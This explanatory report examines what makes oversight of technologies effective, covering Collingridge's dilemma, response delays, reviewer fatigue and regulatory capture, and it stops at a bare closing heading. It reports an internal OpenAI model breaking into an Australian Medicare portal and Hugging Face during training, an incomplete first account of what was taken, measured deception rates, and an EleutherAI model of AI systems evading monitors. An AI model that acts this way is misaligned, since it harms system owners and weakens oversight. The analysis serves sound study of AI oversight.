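# What makes oversight of powerful technologies effective, and how AI measures up

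## What it means to oversee and correct a technology

Oversight of a technology means watching it, and the people who build or run it, to judge whether something must change. Correction means removing or limiting a fault once someone has found it. An overseer can be a regulator, auditor, court, company board or independent tester. Countries have set up overseers for medicines, aircraft, nuclear reactors and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). All overseers make mistakes, such as approving something that turns out to be harmful, missing a warning or restricting something safe. How well oversight works therefore depends a good deal on how soon someone notices a mistake and how hard it is to correct.

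### Five steps, and how each can fail

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight of AI systems as a feedback loop. An overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides on a response and intervenes, and the effects then feed into the next round of monitoring. Checking those effects should count as a separate step because institutions can easily leave it out. The loop then has five steps: detect, judge, decide, act, and check the result.

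Imagine a blood-pressure tablet that causes serious liver damage in one in 5,000 users each year. A one-year trial with 3,000 patients has about a 55 per cent chance of producing no cases, so the tablet may well reach the market with no known liver risk. If 2 million people then take it, about 400 will suffer liver damage each year, but they will see hundreds of different doctors, and a doctor with a single case may blame alcohol. To detect the problem, someone has to collect the reports in one place. To judge whether the tablet is responsible, someone has to know how many liver cases to expect among 2 million people who never took it. If the tablet looks responsible, an agency has to decide whether to withdraw it, add a warning or restrict it to certain patients. If the agency withdraws it, pharmacists have to clear their shelves and doctors have to move patients to another drug. Finally,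 someone has to check whether the injuries stop. If they continue, a second product may contain the same ingredient, or the recall letter may never have arrived.

If any step fails, the patients are roughly where they were before. Excellent statistics don't help them if the agency cannot order a withdrawal, and the power to withdraw a drug goes unused if nobody collects reports. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) mentions a crude measure with the same property, which multiplies the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. If any rate is zero, the product is zero, and modest weaknesses compound. If five steps each succeed 90% of the time, independently of one another, all five succeed together only 59% of the time. Real loops can do better, since a fault missed one year may be caught the next.

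Judging is harder to repair than the other steps. Manheim and Homewood note that reviewers overlook errors either because they are fallible or because they lack the understanding to recognise that kind of failure. More review helps only with the first problem. A second analyst may catch a slip in the liver figures, but ten analysts who do not know the normal rate of liver disease will all miss an abnormal one.

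### Monitoring, oversight and control

Writers on governance often use "control", "monitoring" and "oversight" interchangeably, which can obscure the fact that a body with the title of overseer may have very little influence. Cullen and Brennan (2017), in *Differentiating control, monitoring and oversight*, drew on 25 interviews and a focus group with investment fund directors and concluded that fund boards could not perform all three of the roles others assume they perform.

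Monitoring is narrower than oversight or control. Gaube and colleagues define it as continuing observation of a system against some benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a legal standard, so it supplies little more than the first step of the loop. Oversight adds a judgment about whether something must change, and control acts on the system directly. Manheim and Homewood define control as technical and operational measures, before or during use, that prevent a failure, while oversight either comes afterwards or belongs to management and policy. For example, a speed limiter in a lorry is control, and a crash investigation is oversight. They call the two together "supervision".

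Oversight can prevent harm only through some form of control. Testers who find dangerous behaviour before a product's release cannot prevent harm unless somebody can change the product or hold it back. The line between oversight and control depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory inspector who rejects bad items. One can describe the inspector as overseeing an automated line, or as part of a larger system that controls its own output. They ask only that an organisation state which description it is using and show that the arrangement addresses the risk.

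The rest of this report uses several terms from the field of AI. A *model* is a program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data, whereas ordinary software follows rules that programmers wrote. Training sets the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the model, and whoever holds the weights can run the model and copy it. The company that trains a model is its *developer*. *Deployment* means putting the model to use, either with the public or within the developer's company. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. An *evaluator* is an organisation that tests models or examines a developer's safety practices.

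For a simple AI system, the loop looks much as it does for the tablet. Gaube and colleagues describe a hospital tool that searches head scans for bleeding. A radiologist overrides a wrong result for one patient, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns over many patients, and a clinical lead can suspend the tool for the kinds of cases it gets wrong. This works only if the radiologist has time to look. Manheim and Homewood point out that human intervention fails when a system does harm faster than people can understand and react. They doubt that monitoring a model in real time as it changes complex software gives meaningful protection, because even the programmers who maintain such software often cannot tell what a change will do. A developer that publishes its model's weights will generally have no oversight of the systems that others build with them, and those others can remove the safeguards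 by further training.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Even a complete loop may come round too late. The British scholar David Collingridge gave this problem its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, a society must know about them and must still be able to change the technology. Early on it can make changes but does not know which ones it needs. By the time the harms are plain, in the words that Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote from the book, "control has become costly and slow". (Collingridge means by "control" a society's whole ability to steer a technology, which is much wider than control in Manheim and Homewood's sense.)

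Collingridge's example was the motor car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could have altered the car easily, but nobody could have foreseen smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time people could see the damage, the car was very hard to alter. Collingridge called the process that made it so entrenchment, in which other technologies and habits come to depend on the first one until changing it means changing all of them.

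Entrenchment can also distort the evidence used to judge a decision. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners forecast generous growth in demand and build large power stations to be safe. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and use more, so to anyone who checks later, both the forecast and the decision to build appear to have been right.

Collingridge's dilemma rests on assumptions about time, knowledge and power, which *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) sets out, but these assumptions do not always hold. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, about forty years of environmental and safety regulation refute the dilemma in its starkest form. A new technology often does harm through a familiar mechanism. A new engine, for example, still emits gases whose chemistry regulators understand. Less was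 known about the risks of nuclear power and civil aviation, since severe accidents are rare and have complex causes. But these technologies were easier to control, because competent organisations ran the systems and engineers could build in several layers of protection.

The same article lists cases that remain difficult, including risks from newly discovered mechanisms, risks that depend on how people respond to an invention, and capabilities that are diffuse and hard to define. General-purpose AI models seem to fit the last two. The article also reports that regulation usually lagged behind the harm and then caught up, which counts as success only if the damage does not suddenly become irreversible in the meantime.

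### Choosing decisions that one can afford to get wrong

Collingridge's answer was to make decisions whose failure people can discover and survive, rather than look for decisions that experts can prove right in advance. Genus and Stirling trace this approach to the philosopher of science Karl Popper, who argued that science progresses when researchers expose their conjectures to tests that could refute them. On this view, called fallibilism, error is a normal part of human thinking, and the rational response is to make errors visible. Collingridge applied the idea to technology policy by treating a decision about a new technology as a conjecture too.

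He contrasted this with what he called the justificationist view, which holds that a decision is rational only if one can fully justify it. People usually justify a decision under risk by listing the possible outcomes, giving each a probability *p* and a value *v*, and choosing the option with the largest sum of *p* × *v*. With a young technology, nobody can complete the list, let alone fill in the probabilities. Collingridge called this condition ignorance. Horner, who applies the argument to computer ethics, notes that the difficulty is logical, since full information exists only about the past.

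A planner who doesn't know what a decision will lead to can still compare options by how hard a mistake would be to find and undo. Collingridge offered several overlapping criteria. A decision is *corrigible* if people can discover a mistake in it quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage and costs little to fix. *Controllability* is how effectively, how soon and at what cost the wider society can change the direction of a whole technology. *Flexibility* means keeping other options open so that nobody has to rely on one technology. It favours many small units over a few very large ones, at some loss of economies of scale. A technology is *insensitive to error* if people soon find and correct a wrong choice, and the final outcome differs little from what the right choice would have brought.

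*Control cost* underlies all four. Genus and Stirling report it as the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. Collingridge does not seem to have kept strictly to that meaning. In a passage that Croy quotes, high control costs are the price one pays for corrigibility, which makes them sound like a cost accepted in advance in case a decision proves wrong. The definition is closer to the cost of correcting the mistake afterward, which is the more useful sense.

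If a mistake does harm at a rate *h*, takes a time *d* to discover and a further time *r* to remedy, and the remedy costs *c*, the total loss is roughly *h*(*d* + *r*) + *c*. The tablet injured 400 people a year. If the harm takes two years to discover and the tablet takes another six months to withdraw, the loss is 1,000 injuries plus the control cost of finding every patient another drug. Discovering the harm in three months and withdrawing the tablet in one more would reduce the injuries to about 133. A health service can build the reporting system needed for this faster response without foreseeing liver damage.

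Society must still pay to keep a technology corrigible, though, and Croy raises a serious objection about that cost. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring exhaust fumes, because nobody knew they would need monitoring. If ignorance is as deep as Collingridge claims, the cost of corrigibility is as unknowable as everything else. Even if some mistakes are certain, they may not be bad enough to justify the expense, and a society that urgently needs a cure may reasonably accept a less flexible path. Collingridge held that planners can judge a system's flexibility from the system alone, without predicting how the world will treat it. He was partly right, because the signs of inflexibility he listed, such as long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on special infrastructure, are visible before any harm occurs. Planners can therefore at least rank the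 options, but to decide how much to pay for a more flexible one, they need some forecast of how severe the mistakes might be. Croy makes the more modest proposal that, while knowledge is scarce, society should pursue several lines of development and make sure that some of them are corrigible.

Genus and Stirling, who are broadly sympathetic to Collingridge, find a different gap in his work. He wanted the people whom a technology affects to take part in decisions about it, but he does not say how to identify them in advance or how they could gain influence over far stronger companies and ministries. This matters for the second step of the loop, because whether a fault is important depends on who judges it. An overseer may carry out all five steps efficiently and still serve the wrong people.

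### The features that make correction possible

There is no agreed list of what effective oversight requires. Gaube and colleagues complain that the field lacks a common foundation, and their own conditions for successful monitoring and intervention only partly overlap with Collingridge's criteria. Genus and Stirling draw another set from his work, adding inclusion, openness and diversity. Seven features are still worth separating, because each guards against a different way oversight can fail and each builds on an idea in Collingridge's work.

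*Acting in time* means warning and responding before the harm has spread or the technology has become entrenched. Collingridge's dilemma is about the difficulty of doing this. *Independence* means that the overseer does not rely on those it oversees, which protects it from capture, the state in which it serves their interests. This criterion extends Collingridge's complaint that experts grow dogmatic where scrutiny is weak. In the 1930s, for example, the findings of one leading authority on lead fixed a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. *Authority* is the power to demand information and to order a halt. Without it, an overseer cannot achieve the controllability Collingridge describes.

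*The power to leave* lets users, staff or customers abandon a system that is failing them. It depends on what Collingridge called flexibility, because people can leave only if they have an alternative. *More than one overseer* makes it possible for one body to catch a fault that another misses. Collingridge expected experts to disagree, and he thought that learning by trial and error requires several interest groups to share power, each with a veto. *Reversibility* keeps decisions possible and easy to undo, which corresponds to corrigibility and low control cost. It also includes the value of waiting for better information before committing. *Selection among systems already in use* lets some variants spread and others disappear depending on how they perform. It extends Collingridge's preference for small steps and many small units, where the failure of any one unit does limited damage.

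## Acting in time

The loss formula for the blood-pressure tablet assumed that injuries arrive at a steady rate, so that each month of delay costs as much as the one before. Many harms grow instead, and some reach a point after which nobody can undo them. An overseer facing such a harm has a deadline:

*t*(detect) + *t*(judge) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) < *t*(harm)

Here *t*(harm) is the time from the start of the fault until the damage becomes serious or lasting. Checking the result comes afterwards, but if the first correction fails, a second attempt has to finish within that same time.

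Suppose a fault causes ten injuries a month at first and the rate doubles every four months. It will injure about 58 people if it is stopped after four months and about 400 if it is stopped after a year, so a delay three times as long leads to about seven times as many injuries.

Because the steps follow one another, speeding up a step that takes an hour barely helps if another takes two months. Inspections at fixed intervals add more delay. An inspector who visits once a year may find a fault almost a year late, and anything that doubles every four months grows eightfold between visits. Some steps can overlap, however. An agency can suspend a product while it is still judging the evidence, though it will sometimes suspend a harmless one.

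Legislation is usually far too slow to serve as the loop itself. For example, *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts that the European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, before AI agents were in wide use, and that the Act entered into force in August 2024. Legislators have since postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so the earliest will take effect more than six and a half years after the proposal. A statute can, however, set up a body that works faster than the legislature.

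### How much delay a correction can bear

Control theory, the mathematics of steering a system by feedback, gives a limit on delay. Let *x* be the distance by which something has drifted from an acceptable level. Left alone, the drift grows in proportion to its own size at rate *a*. An overseer pushes back with strength *k*, but responds to a measurement that is *T* months old:

d*x*/d*t* = *a* *x*(*t*) − *k* *x*(*t* − *T*)

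With no delay, any *k* greater than *a* brings the drift back to zero. With a long delay, the overseer keeps pushing after the problem has already shrunk, overshoots into needless restriction, and then relaxes too late. The swings get larger each time. *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (2025), a paper in control theory, works through this equation and shows that the drift dies away only if *k* is greater than *a* and

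*T* < arccos(*a*/*k*) / √(*k*² − *a*²)

The right-hand side is always smaller than 1/*a*, however strong the response is, so *aT* must be below 1. An unchecked quantity multiplies by about 2.7 in a time of 1/*a*, so an overseer at this limit is reacting to a figure little more than a third of the true one.

For a quantity that doubles every four months, *a* is ln 2 / 4, or 0.173 a month, and the delay *T* must be under about 5.8 months. Only the weakest response that still works can tolerate a delay that long. If the overseer pushes back at twice the rate the drift grows (*k* = 2*a*), the limit falls to about 3.5 months. An overseer who notices late will naturally push harder, but that shortens the delay the system can tolerate.

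Real delays vary from case to case. *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops* (2009) proves that a system with varying delays is stable if it would be stable with a fixed delay equal to their average. An occasional slow response therefore doesn't necessarily destabilize a system that responds quickly on average, but this doesn't help if the harm in the slow case is irreversible.

The limit applies to overseers who respond in proportion to their latest measurement. An overseer who can accurately forecast the present from old data can tolerate a longer delay. An overseer can also order a halt, which is not a proportional response.

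A more important caution is that harm need not grow at the same pace as capability. Four months is a plausible doubling time for AI capability, since EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, assumes three to seven months for the amount of AI-development work that AI systems do. But EleutherAI also cites monitoring figures from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, that put the rate of deception in real use at roughly 4.8% for its model o3 and 1.6% for the later GPT-5.2 Thinking. The rate fell by two-thirds as the models became more capable, though the number of deceptions still rose if people gave the later model more than three times as much work. The 5.8 months is best taken as illustrating how short the budget could be. An overseer would need the growth rate of the harm itself to set a real deadline, and for most AI risks nobody has measured it.

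### The Medicare portal

A case from 2026 has exact enough dates to show where delays occur. In June, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it used only internally. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), citing the company's statement, reports that one task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics, but it got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and created files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

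Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. The dates below are in Australian time.

| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 days |
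| From the email to its first reading | 10 to 11 September | about 36 hours |
| From the first reading to confirmation of the security flaw | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |

Notice came 83 days after the access, or 84 days counting from the California date of the access (18 June) to the Australian date of the email.

Detection took about two-thirds of the 83 days, and it might have taken longer. OpenAI found the access while looking back through billions of training and evaluation runs, a search it began only after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Australian government systems also failed to detect the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

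OpenAI spent the next 29 days judging and deciding, a delay that is harder to excuse because it already had the incident on record. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI concedes that it should have handled its response better. It may have spent some of that month working out what the model had taken. If so, the result was still unreliable. In the email of 10 September, OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but the later statement reported by IT-Online lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

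OpenAI sent the email to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff check the inbox once a day and began validating the report only after the weekend. According to Information Age, word of the email took nine days to reach both the Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute.

Whether 83 days was too long depends on the harm in question. The intrusion happened at around four or five in the morning, so stopping it would have required a response within minutes, and no notice to Canberra could have come soon enough. But the flaw that let the model in stayed open to anyone else who found it while the agency knew nothing, and a prompt email would have shortened that exposure by weeks. EleutherAI reports that the time organisations take to detect a cyber intrusion has fallen over a decade from about 205 days to about 11, but the proportion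 of intrusions they detect themselves has stayed near 43%.

### Why a test at release comes too late

Many safety regimes check products mainly when they go on sale. Such a check would have missed the model in the Medicare case, because OpenAI did not intend to release it. The model ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, and it did its damage during training and evaluation, when a developer is supposed to be finding out whether a model is safe.

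Developers give models tools and internet access to train them as agents, and their staff may use a model for months before customers do. The risks in this period include intrusions into other people's systems, theft of the weights, and sabotage of the developer's own research. For all of these, *t*(harm) starts when the model first gets the relevant access. An evaluator who sees only the finished version may start after the deadline has passed.

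Gardhouse and colleagues find a related weakness in the AI Act, which they read as assuming that a system has clear boundaries when it enters use and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. An agent that plans its own steps fits these assumptions poorly. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic, another developer, had its model Claude run a vending machine. The first attempt lost money. A second attempt, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, went much better in Anthropic's offices. That result predicted little about how the same system would perform at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

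*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives two reasons to expect this. Developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list in advance all the sequences of actions an agent might take. Testing long sequences also costs much more than testing single answers, and most organisations that use agents cannot afford reliable coverage.

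Tests also miss problems that later tests of the same model find. EleutherAI compared the scores Anthropic published for the same models in successive safety reports, each using a newer version of an automated audit. Measured misbehaviour tended to rise from report to report, although the models had not changed. The increase could partly reflect stricter scoring, since the AI models judging the results also changed. Still, it suggests that developers should keep old models and re-examine them, as a drug agency keeps collecting reports on a drug after approving it.

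Developers can test a model as its abilities and access change, rather than only at release. They can test it before it gets live internet access in training, at intervals as training goes on, and before staff begin to rely on it. A quantity that doubles every four months would grow by only 19% between monthly tests. Embedded evaluators, outsiders with nearly the same access as employees, could run some of the tests. But a clean result on a half-trained model becomes outdated as training continues, so a developer pays for many tests that are useful only briefly. A test at release is also still necessary for dangers that arise only once the public has access, such as customers who want to misuse the model.

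### When reviewers cannot keep up

If tests cannot cover everything an agent might do, someone has to watch it at work, and this is where the time budget is tightest. Suppose agents refer 1,200 actions a day to a team that can properly examine 1,000. After 50 working days, 10,000 actions are in the queue and each new one has to wait ten days. The institution's delay then rises with the volume of work instead of staying fixed.

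In practice, reviewers rarely let the queue build up. They work faster instead, and miss more faults. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly give an agent permission to continue stop paying close attention to what they approve. Reviewers also tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong (automation bias), and they agree more readily with an answer if they see it before forming their own. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents take similar shortcuts, assuming that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its automatic tests.

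Long use may also weaken the skills that review requires. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, in which operators get less practice as machines do more, and so are less ready when the machines fail. Mitchell and colleagues think the same problem affects AI agents. They add that poor oversight could compound, because developers train later models on human feedback, which would include careless approvals.

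Decades of research on automation strongly support their claim about the loss of attention. But much of their evidence on AI agents comes from early studies and programmers' accounts of their own experience, so the size of the effect there remains uncertain. The remedies they propose, such as deliberate pauses at consequential steps, rotation of reviewers and practice without the machine, mostly slow the work down, which gives a company that adopted agents for their speed a reason to resist these remedies.

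Automatic monitors can review far more than people can, but people still have to sort the real alarms from the false ones. OpenAI's retrospective review covered billions of runs. A monitor that wrongly flagged only one run in a million would produce 1,000 false alarms for every billion. Services Australia had a smaller version of this problem when a major developer's notice about its own model's intrusion entered the same inbox as tips from the public.

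### A race between misbehaviour and supervision

What happens over years, if AI systems do more and more of the work of building and checking their successors? EleutherAI has built a mathematical model of this. It divides AI-development work into a cooperative part and an uncooperative part. Uncooperative work tends to produce systems that are harder to oversee and that pass the same tendency on. In simplified notation, the uncooperative share *q* changes according to

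*q*′ = *γ*(*F*ᵤ/*F* − *q*), with *F*ᵤ = (1 − *O*)(*L* + *kq*)

*F*ᵤ is newly produced uncooperative work, *F* is all new work, and *γ* sets how quickly new systems replace old ones. *L* is leakage, the uncooperative work that well-meaning people and systems produce by accident. *k* is how well uncooperative work reproduces itself compared with cooperative work. *O* is the fraction of misbehaviour that developers have found and fixed. Time is measured by the growth of AI labour, so when progress is faster, the same changes take fewer months.

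Supervision enters through *O*. Developers find more ways to detect misbehaviour over time, but uncooperative systems also find more ways to evade detection. Growing automation makes behaviour harder to observe even when no system is trying to hide. Developers can fix only what they have found, and fixes take time. Based on audit scores in five of Anthropic's safety reports, EleutherAI estimates that known kinds of misbehaviour decline by half about every four months. If that decline is treated as the rate at which developers repair known faults, the average fault lasts 5.8 months after discovery, which would use up the entire delay budget for a harm that doubles every four months.

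The central case starts from an observed misbehaviour rate of 2.5% and assumes that monitoring catches half of all misbehaviour, so the uncooperative share starts at 5%. It also assumes that cooperative and uncooperative work reproduce equally well, and that uncooperative systems are twice as good at evasion as cooperative ones are at monitoring. On these assumptions, the uncooperative share passes 10%, EleutherAI's admittedly arbitrary threshold for high risk, about 1.4 years after AI labour equals human labour, and eventually settles near 25%.

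Roughly three times as much monitoring would keep the share below 10%, and so would fixing known faults six times as fast. But even extremely fast repair leaves the share at about 8%, because the undetected part continues to grow. In this model, then, an institution that wants to save time should try to improve detection first.

The model also gives some indication of how much warning to expect. EleutherAI ran it many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, and 35% of the runs ended well. In some runs, observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's when AI labour equalled human labour, and 60% of those ended well. Of the runs where it was higher, 29% did. Uncooperative systems need time to develop new methods of evasion, so a sudden increase in misbehaviour is usually observed before they can hide it, but a gradual one may not be. For every good run there was a bad one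 whose observed rate of misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of it, so a low observed rate is weak evidence of a good outcome.

All of this rests on weak measurements, as EleutherAI acknowledges. The largest assumption is that the kind of misbehaviour now observed will propagate itself into later AI models, which it mostly does not do at present. If only a tenth of it did, the uncooperative share would end at around 1.5%. The model also holds leakage constant and assumes that governments and companies don't change their policies in response to what they see. The numbers are therefore poor forecasts. The finding about detection and repair is more reliable, because nobody can repair a fault they don't know about. The model also assumes that every correction falls on a real fault, which matters for policy because actual overseers who move quickly will sometimes be wrong.

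### Does early action chase false alarms?

*Late lessons from early warnings*, which the European Environment Agency (an EU body) published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013, collects case studies of hazards on which governments acted long after the first credible warnings. Asbestos is the best known. A British factory inspector reported the harm done by its dust in 1898, and Britain banned the last type in common use in 1999. People who distrust early intervention have the opposite worry. They argue that warnings are easy to make and mostly mistaken, so an overseer who acts on them will restrict many harmless things.

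These histories show that delay can do great harm, but they cannot show how often warnings are right, because the agency chose hazards that had turned out to be real. If it had instead chosen warnings that came to nothing, early action would look foolish.

Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner addressed the objection in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume. They searched the literature for cases that critics had called false positives, meaning precautionary restrictions that later proved unnecessary, and examined the 88 they found. Most were real risks, risks on which the science was still unsettled, or alarms that had never led to regulation. They classed only four as regulatory false positives: the American response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation, and a feared return of southern corn leaf blight.

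The count is good evidence against the critics' own list. But the 88 cases are those somebody had complained about in print, not a sample of all warnings or all precautionary measures, so the count does not establish a false-alarm rate of 4 in 88. Needless restrictions on obscure products, with no industry large enough to protest, would not appear.

Restriction also tends to prevent people from gathering the evidence that would show it was a mistake. If an agency bans a harmless chemical, nobody uses it and so nobody learns that it was safe, whereas if the agency permits a dangerous one, injuries eventually accumulate. False negatives therefore come to light more readily than false positives, and some of the cases that Hansen and Tickner left as unsettled may be false alarms that nobody will ever identify. They also left out alarms that led to no regulation, so they did not measure how reliable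 warnings are. That choice is right for judging regulators, but an overseer who receives a new warning wants to know how often such warnings prove true, including those that others ignored.

Even with a reliable rate, an overseer would still have to decide when to act. If *p* is the probability that a warning is true, *L* the loss from ignoring a true warning and *C* the loss from acting on a false one, then acting is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*). If *L* is 19 times *C*, the threshold is 5%. An overseer is right to act on warnings at that threshold, even though 19 out of 20 will be false, as long as the estimates of *C* and *L* are sound.

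The size of *C* depends on what the overseer does. In 1976 the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and a small number developed a paralysing illness. The main lasting US restriction on saccharin was much milder, a warning label, though Congress didn't remove it until 2000. AI overseers face a similar range. If OpenAI had written to Services Australia on 12 August and the finding had proved mistaken, the letter would have wasted a few hours of an analyst's time. Stopping a large training run on a false alarm would be far more expensive, so it reasonably calls for stronger evidence.

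## Independence from the overseen

An overseer that depends on the company it is judging can reach the wrong verdict even if it meets every deadline. Few overseers are completely independent, but they tend to say they are, and their critics tend to disagree. It is more useful to ask narrower questions whose answers an outsider can check in a contract, a budget or a staff list: who appoints the overseer, who pays it, who controls its access to information, who decides what it may publish, and where its staff go to work afterwards.

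An overseer that depends on a company in several of these ways may be captured by it. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of capture, argues that industries generally acquire their regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule may be worth millions to each of five companies but only a few dollars to each member of the public, so the companies put far more effort into influencing it, and they can do so legally.

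### How capture happens without bribery

Suppose a factory's emissions are so close to the legal limit that auditors are evenly split on whether it passes. If a regulator sends one auditor at random, the factory passes half the time. If the factory can commission three reports and submit the best one, it passes 87.5% of the time, even though every auditor was honest. Picking a single auditor with a lenient reputation gives the factory a similar benefit for less money. At the extreme, a company's own employees do the checking, as some of Boeing's did on behalf of the American aviation regulator.

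Payment adds a second pressure, because an auditor who reports the truth about a client risks losing next year's fee. Let *V* be the value of the client's future business, *d* the extra chance of losing it by being truthful, *c* the chance that someone catches a false report, and *P* the penalty for one. An auditor who cared only about money would falsify the report whenever

*dV* > *cP*

Suppose a client is worth $10,000 to an auditor, reporting the truth adds a 50% chance of losing that client, and a false report carries a 1% chance of a $100,000 penalty. On average, falsifying the report saves the auditor $5,000 and costs $1,000. Most auditors care about more than money, but strict auditors lose clients to lenient ones, who after some years do most of the audits.

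A company that controls an overseer's information can mislead it without lying, by leaving out an awkward measurement or answering only the question asked. The overseer's staff also learn the technology from the company's engineers, because nobody else knows it as well, and they tend to pick up the engineers' view of which risks are realistic. If the company can block publication of a report, it can keep the findings from almost everyone except the people who would have to pay for the remedy. Even if the company can only ask for changes, an overseer may leave out a sentence to avoid a week of argument over it.

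An inspector who hopes to join the industry later has a reason to avoid becoming known as difficult. But employers also value skill and rigour, so the hope of a job does not always make an inspector lenient. Banning such moves would also have a drawback, since people who have never worked in a technical industry often cannot tell when companies are fooling them.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence that these arrangements change behaviour comes from Gujarat, an Indian state with some of the country's worst industrial pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

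Since 1996 a court-ordered scheme had required plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to both the plant and the regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and they could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. These safeguards seem to have helped little. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). Even the average recorded price, about 24,000 rupees, was less than honest measurement would have cost at most plants, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement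 and reviewed them only cursorily.

All 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to use private auditors entered the experiment. The researchers chose half of the plants in each region at random and changed four things for them:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
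- They had an independent technical agency make unannounced return visits, with a 20% chance of checking any given reading, usually within a couple of weeks.
- From the start of the second year, they linked the auditors' pay to how accurate the return visits showed them to be.

The first two changes brought *d* close to zero, since a plant could no longer drop an auditor it disliked. The return visits raised *c*. If the checks were independent of one another, an auditor who falsified readings on ten visits had an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked.

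Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just under the limit, where they were presumably less likely to attract attention. On average, auditors reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations below what the return visits found (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings varied). The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80%, or 23 percentage points. The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

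Some auditors in Gujarat worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Earlier psychological research had suggested that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, but these auditors became a good deal more honest when the terms of their work changed.

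Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes only as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The return visits alone might have been enough, or they might have achieved little while plants could still dismiss their auditors. The Gujarat experiment therefore doesn't prove that central payment works without checking. A non-experimental comparison suggests that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the findings may not apply to other sectors or countries.

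### Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima

Gujarat's regulator wanted accurate reports, but Japan's nuclear regulator had a conflict of interest itself. Starting in 2001, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency supervised reactors as part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. The agency's staff rotated through the ministry's other posts, so an official who delayed a reactor could later work for colleagues who wanted more reactors. Retired officials also took jobs with the electricity companies. In January 2011, months after leaving office, a former head of the ministry's energy agency, which included the regulator, became an adviser to TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima Daiichi plant.

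On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and cut off its power, and three reactors melted down. A commission set up by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made and that the industry had captured its regulators. According to the commission, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's operator, had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. The regulators also depended on TEPCO for information. The company calculated in 2008 that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, far higher than the plant was designed for, but gave the regulators that figure only four days before the tsunami.

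In the early 1990s another government body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, considered whether to require plants to prepare for a long power cut. It decided not to, and asked the electricity companies to write the justification.

One accident is not enough to show that a regulator outside the ministry would have demanded a higher sea wall, and the commission already knew about the disaster when it looked for failures. Still, the regulator's place in government, its information and its officials' careers all favoured the industry. In September 2012 the government addressed two of these problems directly. It replaced the agency with a Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the ministry and, in principle, barred the authority's staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power.

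### Evaluators inside AI companies

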